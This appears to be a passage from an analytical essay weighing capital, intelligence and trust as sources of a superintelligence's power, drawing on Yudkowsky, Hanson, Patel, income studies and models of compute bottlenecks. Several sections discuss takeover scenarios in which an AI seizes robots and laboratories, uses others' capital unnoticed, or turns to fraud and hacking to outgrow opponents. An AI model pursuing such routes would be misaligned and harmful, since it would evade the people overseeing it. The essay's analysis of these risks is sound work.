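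Yudkowsky expects high returns, partly because of human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use the gains from science to build themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI system could. He calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and he has no direct measurement of k for AI.

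Yudkowsky also asks how intelligent a system must be to start an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed the idea in 1965, imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, but Yudkowsky thinks much less would be enough. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, over perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human programmers have foresight but try far fewer designs, and in about sixty years they had not set off an explosion. An AI system might succeed by having more foresight than natural selection and trying more designs than people can. As a rough upper limit, he suggests the equivalent of many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working on computer science, and his median guess is well below that. Such a system might still be poor at persuading people. He also allows that early AI systems may be no better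 at redesigning themselves than mice would be at redesigning mice. People would then have to make the improvements until AI could do computer science as well as they can.

This doesn't necessarily mean that intelligence matters more than capital. In a footnote, Yudkowsky says the projects to care about are those with the smartest researchers if better algorithms are worth more than better hardware, and those with the most computers if hardware is worth more.

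### Using the civilisation that already exists

Even an AI that improved itself quickly would have to act in the physical world, where no person can make a microchip alone. This suggests that it would have to grow into a civilisation before it could do much. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this objection in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website If Anyone Builds It (2025). They first point out that AI systems can multiply much faster than people. It takes decades to raise and train a person, but a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running in August 2025, though they put little weight on comparing one copy to one person.

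Second, they argue that an AI could use what people have already built. It could take over existing robots to build better robot factories, and use existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed human industry. They think a superintelligence that began with modern industry would find it fairly easy to build a technological civilisation, since early humans eventually built one starting with nothing.

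Even on this reply, the system needs a great deal of capital. If the same system appeared in 1500 with one computer and a generator, it would have no laboratories to email and no robots to control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the capital need not belong to the AI at the start. But other people own it, and the system could use it only if they agreed, failed to notice or could not stop it. The copies also need computers to run on, so a system with access to one rented server could run far fewer of them than one with access to a whole data centre.

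### The argument as four premises

Together, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments amount to something like this:

1. A system with enough general ability can find ways to obtain resources.
2. Some of those ways need almost no money.
3. The system can reinvest what it obtains, and each round makes it more able or better equipped.
4. Opponents do not stop it before it has grown large.

If all four hold, the size of the initial endowment has little effect on what the system can eventually do.

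The first two premises are the easiest to accept. People with little money already start businesses, commit fraud and break into computers, and a superintelligence should be able to do all of this at least as well. Only one cheap method has to work. If six independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of success, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

However, the attempts can affect whether the fourth premise holds, because a failed break-in can alert the people who would prevent the next one, and a successful attempt can too. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worries about a trading AI that gathers trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would close its stock markets rather than let a single trader dominate them to that extent.

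The argument therefore depends mostly on the third and fourth premises, which depend on each other because the faster the system grows, the less time opponents have to respond, and very fast growth may leave them none. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) complains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often treat arguments that very bad outcomes are possible as if they showed that such outcomes were likely. The same caution applies here. If each premise independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. The premises are probably not independent, since a system that was exceptionally good at finding resources would also be harder to stop, so the true figure could be higher.

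### Hanson's objection about small projects

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the third premise in the strong form that a small project would need. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that he and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, and that Hanson returned to it in 2014. The 2011 motion was that those who first reached an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He adds that the shift probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

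In 2014, after reading Bostrom's book, Hanson asked how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could improve software faster than everyone else combined. Everyone else is innovating too, and if better software helps them almost as much, the whole economy speeds up and the project gains little ground. The project could keep its discoveries secret to prevent copying, but then it would earn nothing from selling them. Hanson compares imagining Bostrom's scenario to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and imagining a single blacksmith creating it. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

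The required growth is extreme. A project with one millionth of the world's resources would have to double its holdings about twenty times to match everyone else, even if no one else grew. To do so in ten weeks, it would have to double them every three and a half days.

Hanson's objection depends on innovation coming in many small steps. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he tells the research group AI Impacts that most innovation consists of "lots of little things" with an occasional larger one. In a passage Luke Muehlhauser quotes, he says that the high-level design of AI systems made only a modest difference to their performance over sixty years of research. He argues in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that it is rare for a technical advance to be very large, to improve abilities broadly, or to give one project a powerful technology that it keeps secret for long, so an advance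 with all three properties would be rarer still.

According to the episode description for Hanson and Hanania (2023), *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, he also argues that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI being able to copy and redesign itself, and a firm can't copy its best employee or redesign that employee's brain.

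### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answers that whether a leader keeps pulling away depends on whether its improvements spread. He accepts that knowledge spreads between countries, and says this is why the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling away. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at 3, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. But early humans pulled away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees. An AI project would be more like the early humans if it kept its methods secret, or if AI systems differed so much that one could not use another's improvements.

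He also disputes that a project would always want to sell its discoveries. In a deliberately extreme example, a simple trick gives whoever finds it superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds. A rival is unlikely to find the trick in that time, and the discoverer would gain more by using it than by selling it for a billion dollars. The larger and faster the returns from a discovery, the less it matters that knowledge normally spreads.

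Yudkowsky expects one project to pull ahead, but he grants Hanson that many AI systems might instead trade improvements, with none getting far ahead. Open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he says that this and Hanson's argument that AI designs may become more alike made him take that possibility more seriously. Even then, people might fall behind all of the systems, because a human brain can't install a better algorithm.

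This disagreement matters for the claim about capital because Christiano's model, in which owners keep their starting shares, assumes that all owners earn the same return. That assumption is plausible if improvements spread quickly, but not if they stay with one system.

Later events have supported Yudkowsky on one point. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews his disagreement with Hanson about Cyc, a project to give an AI knowledge of the world through a large collection of stored facts. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was unpromising, and modern language models far outperform it without using anything from it. This is evidence against the idea that AI would have to acquire its abilities one piece at a time. It is much weaker evidence that a powerful AI could start with few resources, because the companies that built those models spent enormous sums on computing power.

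*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also criticizes Hanson's use of history, arguing that past economic growth is a useful guide only after we have some idea of how the new technology works. For example, nobody would use growth trends to predict what a 100-megaton bomb would do to a city. This warning is fair, but it doesn't explain how a small project would outgrow everyone else.

### How much a small advantage is worth

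Gwern argues that a superintelligence might not need to be vastly better than its competitors. He is responding to the writer Ramez Naam, who thinks that intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as capable as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as capable as the team, which is about 70 per cent of the AI's own level. Gwern replies that the AI could match its own level by copying itself. He adds that Naam holds computing power fixed, while a capable system could obtain more. That second reply is compatible with the case for capital, because if each step in intelligence needs more computing power than the last, a system that can't pay for it will stop improving.

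Gwern's other argument is that a slight improvement in ability can have large effects in competition. A runner who is a fraction of a second faster wins the whole prize. A shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes may gain a major advantage, because the industry's profit margins are only a few per cent. He also compares the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. Their ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94 per cent of games, but about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

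Long plans reward ability in a similar way. If a plan has fifty steps and fails when any one of them fails, an agent with a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right has about an 8 per cent chance of completing it. Raising the chance for each step to 99 per cent raises the chance of completing the plan to about 60 per cent. This may be the best reason to expect a superintelligence to succeed where clever people with little money usually fail, since acquiring a fortune or taking over a company requires many correct decisions in a row.

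But the players in a chess match start with equal pieces, so Komodo's advantage shows what skill is worth when material is equal, not how much missing material skill could replace. In Gwern's example from investing, capital even makes skill more valuable. He says that an edge of 1 per cent a year in the stock market is worth a billionaire's fortune. In the first year, that edge would bring in an extra $1 billion for an investor with $100 billion, but only $100 for an investor with $10,000.

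An investor with a thousandth of a rival's wealth who gained 1 per cent on the rival every year would take centuries to catch up, but one who gained 1 per cent every day would catch up in about two years. Whether a small advantage can make up for a small stake therefore depends heavily on how often the system can reinvest.

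## The case that organisation and trust decide

An investor who compounds a small advantage still needs brokers to accept orders and courts to enforce contracts. Some writers think most power comes from such cooperation. If they are right, a superintelligence's impact depends most on how many people will work with it and do what it asks, more than on its capital or its intelligence.

### Patel on authority

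Dwarkesh Patel and Trammell argued that the richest and most patient owners will end up with nearly everything. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that intelligence and power are different things. He recalls defining intelligence to someone much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve goals, and being asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, he argues, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and he suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this skill than with height.

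His explanation is that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about this because they reward strategic reasoning alone. A Go player's stones never refuse to move. (Diplomacy is an odd example, since its players win largely by persuading one another.)

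Dwarkesh Patel accepts that an AI system could have a politician's skills and drives, but he doubts that current training produces them, because companies train their systems to do valuable tasks such as coding, and being good at coding brings little power. One reader of his blog objects that the institutions making AI systems smarter also deploy them in the economy, the media and government, so capability and reach grow together. That may well be true, but the system then gets its reach from the institution, which is close to Patel's point.

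Patel also gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, and this helped it build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms, in which AI systems do the work, to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. He thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone.

Another reader replies that outcompeting and outthinking are much the same, since Amazon beats its rivals by thinking hard about supply chains, stock and land. The success of automated firms wouldn't settle the dispute, because they, like Amazon, would combine capital, intelligence and organisation, and their profits wouldn't show which of the three they needed most.

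### Culture and tools

Like the commenters on Bostrom's book, David Chapman credits human power mostly to accumulated culture in *Better without AI*. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, until technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He thinks the industrial revolution almost certainly had nothing to do with a rise in innate intelligence.

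If human power grew enormously while brains stayed the same, brains can't explain the growth, though they may have been necessary for it. Chimpanzees had the same few thousand years and accumulated nothing comparable, and the human abilities that let culture accumulate, such as language and teaching, depend on a brain about three times as heavy as theirs. The comparison is also weak evidence for either side because it has a sample size of one, as *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out.

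The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power, a distinction that fits Chapman's history (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is roughly how well a system performs tasks, and power is roughly how much it can change its surroundings. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects the picture of it as something like a separate species. On this view, people became powerful by using tools, and AI is another tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control, with more and more human work consisting of supervising AI.

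The distinction between capability and power is useful because a system can know how to run a port without anyone letting it run one. But we can't infer from the definitions that this gap will last, because that depends on what people will allow. Suppose a shipping company lets an AI system approve cargo without a human check, and its ships leave port a day earlier. Its competitors would have a good reason to do the same. If they did, the systems' capability would have become power with everyone's consent.

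### Test scores, income and wealth

Researchers can test, at least for people, Patel's claim that intelligence and success are only loosely connected. Jay Zagorsky used a survey that followed a large group of young Americans for decades. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure based on his data, reports a correlation of 0.30 between the test scores of 7,403 participants and their later income, so differences in scores account for about 9 per cent of the variation in income. *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) found that, with other factors held constant, each extra IQ point went with $234 to $616 more income a year. It found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth.

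The British evidence has the same pattern. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, studied 5,858 people born in a single week of 1970 who had taken eight tests at age ten. Their scores correlated at 0.21 with their household income at age 46 and at 0.13 with their savings at that age.

The weak link between intelligence and wealth matters here because wealth is capital. If intelligence easily turned into capital, clever people would be clearly richer, but they are only slightly richer or, in Zagorsky's comparison, not detectably so. His comparison may understate the effect of intelligence. If he controlled for anything that intelligence improves, such as schooling, he removed part of that effect. Gladstone and Barrett add that a straight-line model can miss a curved relationship.

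Researchers disagree about whether the link between cognitive ability and pay weakens among top earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on cognitive tests taken as military conscripts. Pay rose strongly with ability overall. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or about 115 on an IQ scale, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were also unrelated to their cognitive ability.

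The plateau does not appear in Finland. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used similar conscription tests and found a nearly identical pattern for the bottom 90 per cent of earners, but above that the Finnish curve became steeper. Men in the top 1 per cent of earners scored at the 80th percentile on average, compared with about the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö considered differences in how the two countries define earnings and in how seriously conscripts took the test, but called the discrepancy "a mystery". *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) confirmed the steeper curve with data on more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The top 1 per cent scored about one standard deviation above median earners, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*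 (2024).

The studies disagree about the slope at the top but barely about the level. In all three countries, the average top earner is bright but not extraordinary. A moderate correlation between test scores and income would produce this result even if every extra point of ability helped as much as the last, so it doesn't show that intelligence stops mattering beyond a certain point. If incomes are put on a scale where they follow a normal distribution, the top 1 per cent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.30, their expected test score is 0.30 × 2.7, or about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

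Luck can flatten the curve further. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. The most skilled agents still do very well, but they are few, and some of the many moderately skilled agents overtake them through early luck. The most successful agents are therefore less skilled on average than those who do slightly less well.

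Position can also raise pay when ability stays the same. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that pay in Swedish finance surged although the measured talent of its workers did not improve, either on average or at the top. They conclude that finance workers captured rents, which are pay above what was needed to attract them. This is perhaps the clearest human evidence for Patel's view, though access to other people's capital might explain the higher pay equally well.

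### Individuals and nations

Patel, citing the economist Garett Jones, says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but national IQ is strongly correlated with national outcomes. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers, since people in smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors.

The national correlations are larger. *Cultural values, national personality characteristics, and intelligence as correlates of corruption* gives correlations of 0.70 and 0.68 between intelligence and national wealth, taken from two books by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen. Other researchers have heavily criticised those data, partly because the samples from many poor countries were small or unrepresentative. Wealth also pays for schools, food and medicine that raise test scores, so national wealth may cause higher scores rather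 than the other way round.

Even with perfect data, a higher correlation between averages wouldn't prove spillovers exist. Much of the variation in individual income comes from luck, illness and personal choices, which largely cancel out in an average over millions of people, so the correlation would rise even if nobody's intelligence helped anyone else. A better test would compare how much income rises per IQ point within countries and between them. If the rise between countries were several times larger, and reverse causation didn't account for it, spillovers would be a good explanation.

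### How far the human data reach

All of these studies compare people, who differ from one another far less than a superintelligence would differ from any of them. Correlations shrink when the range is narrow. Suppose ability and success have a correlation of 0.5 in some population. In a group whose ability varies only 30 per cent as much, the correlation would be about 0.17, although each point of ability would still add as much to success. If humans cover a similarly narrow range among possible minds, we would expect weak correlations between humans even if intelligence had a huge effect over the full range.

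The tests don't distinguish well between people at the top, either. The Finnish and Swedish armies summarise the results on a nine-point scale. The highest category is supposed to begin 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a man who barely reached it would get the same score as the best mathematician in the country.

Selection is another problem. Many able people would rather do physics than run a bank or a government, so the data partly measure what people want. Presidents also come from a small group who sought office and had the patience and money to continue. Within that group, intelligence might make little difference even if it helped all of them get in.

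None of this shows that intelligence has a large effect outside the human range. The effect could level off, as Chollet expects. The human data are compatible with both possibilities, so we can't infer from clever people's careers whether a superintelligence would be powerful.

### Replies to Patel

Lucas Klein, commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's blog, asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The answer is presumably no, which suggests that intelligence can matter a lot even if charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power matter too. Klein also asks whether ten more IQ points would make Trump better at achieving his goals, and another reader answers that they would have made him worse at gaining power.

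Some readers object to Patel's narrow definition of intelligence because convincing people is a cognitive skill. A politician has to remember who owes whom a favour, guess what a rival fears and plan several moves ahead. All of that is intelligence as defined at the start, and Bostrom includes social manipulation in his list of superpowers a superintelligence could have.

In people, though, social and cognitive skill are partly separate. The Finnish army also gave conscripts a personality test of 218 yes-or-no questions, covering traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead. Terviö reports a correlation of 0.41 between the two tests, and earnings were related to both in much the same way. Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, found that Swedish men with low earnings or no job tended to lack the traits a psychologist assessed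 by interview more than they lacked cognitive ability. Above median earnings, cognitive ability predicted earnings better.

An AI system need not share this human division. In a long reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer imagines a system with a great physicist's grasp of theory and Trump's social intuition. It could also talk to everybody at once. One reader of the blog compares this to an election in which only one candidate can speak to every voter individually. Another answers that such a system can reach people faster than they can check who approved what it does. People who enjoy talking to the system may still refuse to give it their passwords.

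Klein also disputes Patel's contrast between one AI and many firms. He agrees that AI collectives will outcompete everyone, but points out that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself, transfer memories and share what it has learned. A human company needs contracts, managers and pay to get its staff to cooperate, but copies with the same goals might need much less of this.

This is a better answer to the point about organisation than to the point about trust. Copies can cooperate, though copies with different tasks and information might still get in each other's way. But they can't give themselves permission to use somebody else's property, and a bank that refuses to open an account for one copy can refuse the others too.

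### Is trust a third input?

Like capital, trust builds up slowly, brings returns (a borrower with a good record pays less interest), and can disappear after one bad failure. It is harder to transfer, however. An AI system could leave its servers to a successor, but people who trusted the old version might want to test the new one.

Authority also brings control over capital, since a president can direct a government's budget without owning it. Part of Patel's example therefore supports the case for capital. But a president who leaves office loses control of that budget while keeping the same intelligence and personal fortune, so the power must have come from something other than intelligence or ownership.

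Trust is plausibly a product of intelligence over years, since a system that gives excellent advice will earn it, but this is less likely to hold at a given moment. Two copies of one AI system might have equal budgets, but one is authorised to sign contracts for a hospital and the other can only draft them. The first will have more impact this week, and neither capital nor intelligence explains the difference. The second might eventually earn the same authority, but if that requires a ten-year safety record, greater intelligence won't shorten the wait.

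Trust is therefore a separate input on the marginal reading of the claim, and partly a product of intelligence on the growth reading. The earlier production function can include trust as a third input alongside capital and intelligence. If all three have equal weight and start at 1, and σ is 0.5, unlimited intelligence alone raises output from 1 to at most 1.5. If capital is unlimited too, output can reach at most 3, because trust is then the scarce input.

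Those ceilings apply only if nothing can replace trust. Fear sometimes can, as it did for Stalin, although he still needed officials and guards who obeyed him. Machines might replace trust more completely. A system that ran its own mines, power stations and chip factories would no longer need human workers to cooperate. But it would first have to buy or seize those facilities, and people could resist or refuse to sell.

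## Can more intelligence make up for less capital?

A system that can't buy or seize all the facilities it could use might still try to manage with fewer. A better engineer wastes less steel, and a better scientist may need fewer experiments to reach the same result. The extent of such savings depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 if intelligence can largely replace capital and below 1 if a shortage of capital limits output.

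σ may differ between settings. In AI research, the capital is mostly computers and the product is better software. Physical production also requires mines, factories and robots. Without extra capital, a system might do well in AI research but badly in physical production.

### Computing power in AI research

An AI system that can do the work of AI researchers but can't get more computers could still improve its own software. It could then run more copies of itself on the same machines, and those copies could improve the software again. Sceptics of this "software-only" intelligence explosion object that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of computers can run only a limited number of tests.

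Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this objection into a question about σ. In their model, the quality of a firm's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

K is the computing power the firm uses for research, L is the number of researchers, human or AI, and F is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, like the one used earlier. θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms let the same hardware run more researchers, so L rises with A while K stays fixed. Whether progress then accelerates without limit depends on σ:

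- If σ is above 1, it does so when φ + λ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this possible, though the evidence is mixed.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight on computing power.
- If σ is below 1, the condition is φ > 1. Even a fixed team of human researchers would then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimate σ from how AI firms responded to changing prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a firm that can easily replace one with the other should have bought much more computing per researcher. If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of computing, computing per researcher would rise about threefold at σ = 0.5 and about 380-fold at σ = 2.58, their baseline estimate. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of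 one firm in one year.

A second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. The largest AI models grew, so a test at close to full size took far more computing in 2024 than in 2016. The number of such tests a firm can run is x · K/T, where T is the computing power it uses to train its main models and x allows for learning from smaller tests. If researchers can learn enough from a test at a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

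Both versions use the same firms and wages, and in both, wages took up a falling share of spending. In the baseline, firms spent a growing share on computing as it got cheaper, which suggests that they were switching to it. In the second version, firms spent a growing share on experiments even though the price of an experiment was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without experiments.

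| Data | σ, computing power and researchers | σ, frontier experiments and researchers |
|---|---|---|
| All firms and years | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors from simulations. They imply 95 per cent intervals of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first main estimate and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of 1, where their own model makes an explosion implausible. (Its interval includes 1.)

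The data are weak. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing in most years. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm in every year, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant. A firm that cut back on experiments as they became expensive would therefore look the same as one that didn't. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate "badly wrong".

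There is also reason to doubt the baseline estimate. If it were correct, adding training computing to the regression shouldn't have changed it, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This test is weak evidence, though, because research computing is assumed to be always a third of training computing. The added variable is therefore a multiple of part of the regression's dependent variable.

Even with perfect data, the estimates wouldn't account for researchers' skill, because L is only the number of researchers. A superintelligence might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. If it could learn from a test at a thousandth of full size what people learn from one at a hundredth, x would rise tenfold, and the same computers could run ten times as many useful experiments. This would help even if σ were zero, and it may be the best way for intelligence to replace computing power. The estimates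 don't cover it because they describe human researchers.

### More tasks and more automated researchers

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) also objects to simply counting researchers. The usual models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Higher capability raises the limit on what automation could achieve, while higher efficiency raises effective compute and therefore the number of automated researchers.

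For example, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and σ between research tasks is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the laboratory can't do more research than about 5,900 people would, even with unlimited effective compute, because humans still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370,000 people. But if the laboratory's computers can only run the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, it still can't do the work of more than 11,000.

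With hardware and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ again allows for duplicated work. When the level of AI technology rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ per cent. In words, efficiency has to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, and human-only tasks have to disappear fast enough that they don't slow everything else down. If only efficiency improves fast enough, people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. If human-only tasks disappear fast enough but efficiency lags, the same computing power gets spread over more and more tasks.

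Each condition holds if the ratio of its left side to its right side exceeds 1. From recent trends, Tadepalli estimates ratios of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The efficiency ratio compares growth in the work that AI does per unit of computing power (about 2.5-fold a year) with growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). The capability ratio is based on the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI models complete in half of their attempts. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before.

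Tadepalli then varied the inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, mainly because published estimates of efficiency differ more than tenfold and the central ratio is barely above 1.

σ matters surprisingly little here. Tadepalli lets it vary between 0 and 0.83, and finds that learning its exact value would remove only about 2 per cent of the uncertainty. Even if σ were 0, the central inputs would still give a capability ratio of about 1.35. The bottleneck in this model consists of human-only tasks, and it shrinks as AI improves, much as taking over new tasks raises the limit in Jones's model. In Whitfill and Wu's model the bottleneck is computing power for experiments, which never grows. Tadepalli leaves experimental computing out and calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks,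 so the 49 per cent assumes away the very thing that Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests could stop progress.

Neither of Tadepalli's conditions includes the amount of hardware. Ten times as many computers would speed up progress at most tenfold. That would bring an explosion sooner, but it couldn't turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. On the growth reading, this suggests that intelligence matters more than capital, unless a rival or a regulator makes the delay matter.

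### From software to physical production

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) concludes that the bottlenecks in AI research don't clearly look strong enough to prevent very rapid gains. But it says almost nobody has worked out how long the resulting AI systems would take to build any particular technology. The only public exception it identifies is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which could double in size within weeks. That design assumes abundant robot labour, so it shows how fast capital might grow once a system has plenty of robots, but not how the system could manage without them.

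Kording and Marinescu give the main argument for a low σ in physical production. They call anything that changes the physical world an effector, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. They argue that intelligence helps by making effectors less wasteful, so it can't add anything more once the waste is gone. As evidence, they point out that information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual economic growth, even at its height in the 1990s and 2000s, while computing power roughly doubled every two years. They also cite a Danish study in which workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 per cent of their time.

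These results fit a low σ, but they fit slow adoption equally well, and early chatbots couldn't run a factory. Kording and Marinescu justify their borrowed σ of 0.6 by arguing that capital in manufacturing resembles their physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The comparison is loose, because assembly-line workers supply physical effort as well as thought.

If σ is below 1, intelligence alone can raise output only up to a ceiling, but that ceiling depends heavily on the exact value of σ and may be too high to matter. With the equal weights used earlier and capital held at 1, unlimited intelligence could raise output at most 2.8-fold if σ were 0.6, 16-fold if it were 0.8 and 512-fold if it were 0.9. At 0.9, intelligence would have to rise about seven-billion-fold to get halfway to the ceiling.

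Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, approaches the same question through the computing power that automation requires. Moravec's paradox is that work people find easy, such as seeing and grasping, often takes a computer far more calculation than mathematics or logic. Bara's example economy combines one cognitive task and one physical task with a Cobb–Douglas function, so σ is 1. Replacing an hour of human cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. People supply 10⁹ hours of labour a year, so computers need 10²³ operations a year to take over the cognitive task and 10³⁰ to take over the physical one. Computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22 per cent annually. It is enough to take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92.

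These dates illustrate the model but are useless as forecasts. If computing power doubled every year instead, they would fall after about 3 and 27 years. Bara also puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the calibration uses 10²² per year, which is more than 30 million times lower. If the figure were converted and nothing else changed, the cognitive task would be automated immediately and the physical task in about six years.

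This model also assumes that computing power can replace physical labour without anyone building robots, so we can't use it to estimate how much a shortage of machines would matter. If AI could never do the model's physical task and a fixed human workforce kept doing it, output would still grow at half the rate of computing power when σ = 1. When σ = 0.6, growth from computing power alone would eventually stop.

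### Amodei's limits and ways round them

Machines are only one of the things that could run short. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay with the air force example, imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists five things that might still hold them back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
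- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic. Even a very powerful AI could predict the movements of three bodies orbiting each other only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
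- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

More capital would ease only some of the limits on Amodei's list. It could pay for a larger particle accelerator, but it couldn't make a cell divide faster or a chaotic system predictable. The list is therefore better evidence that extra intelligence has diminishing returns than that a lack of capital would hold a superintelligence back.

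Amodei expects these limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first, but he thinks an AI system will eventually find ways around most of them. For example, it might invent a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals, design instruments that collect the missing data, or improve clinical trials so that they take less time.

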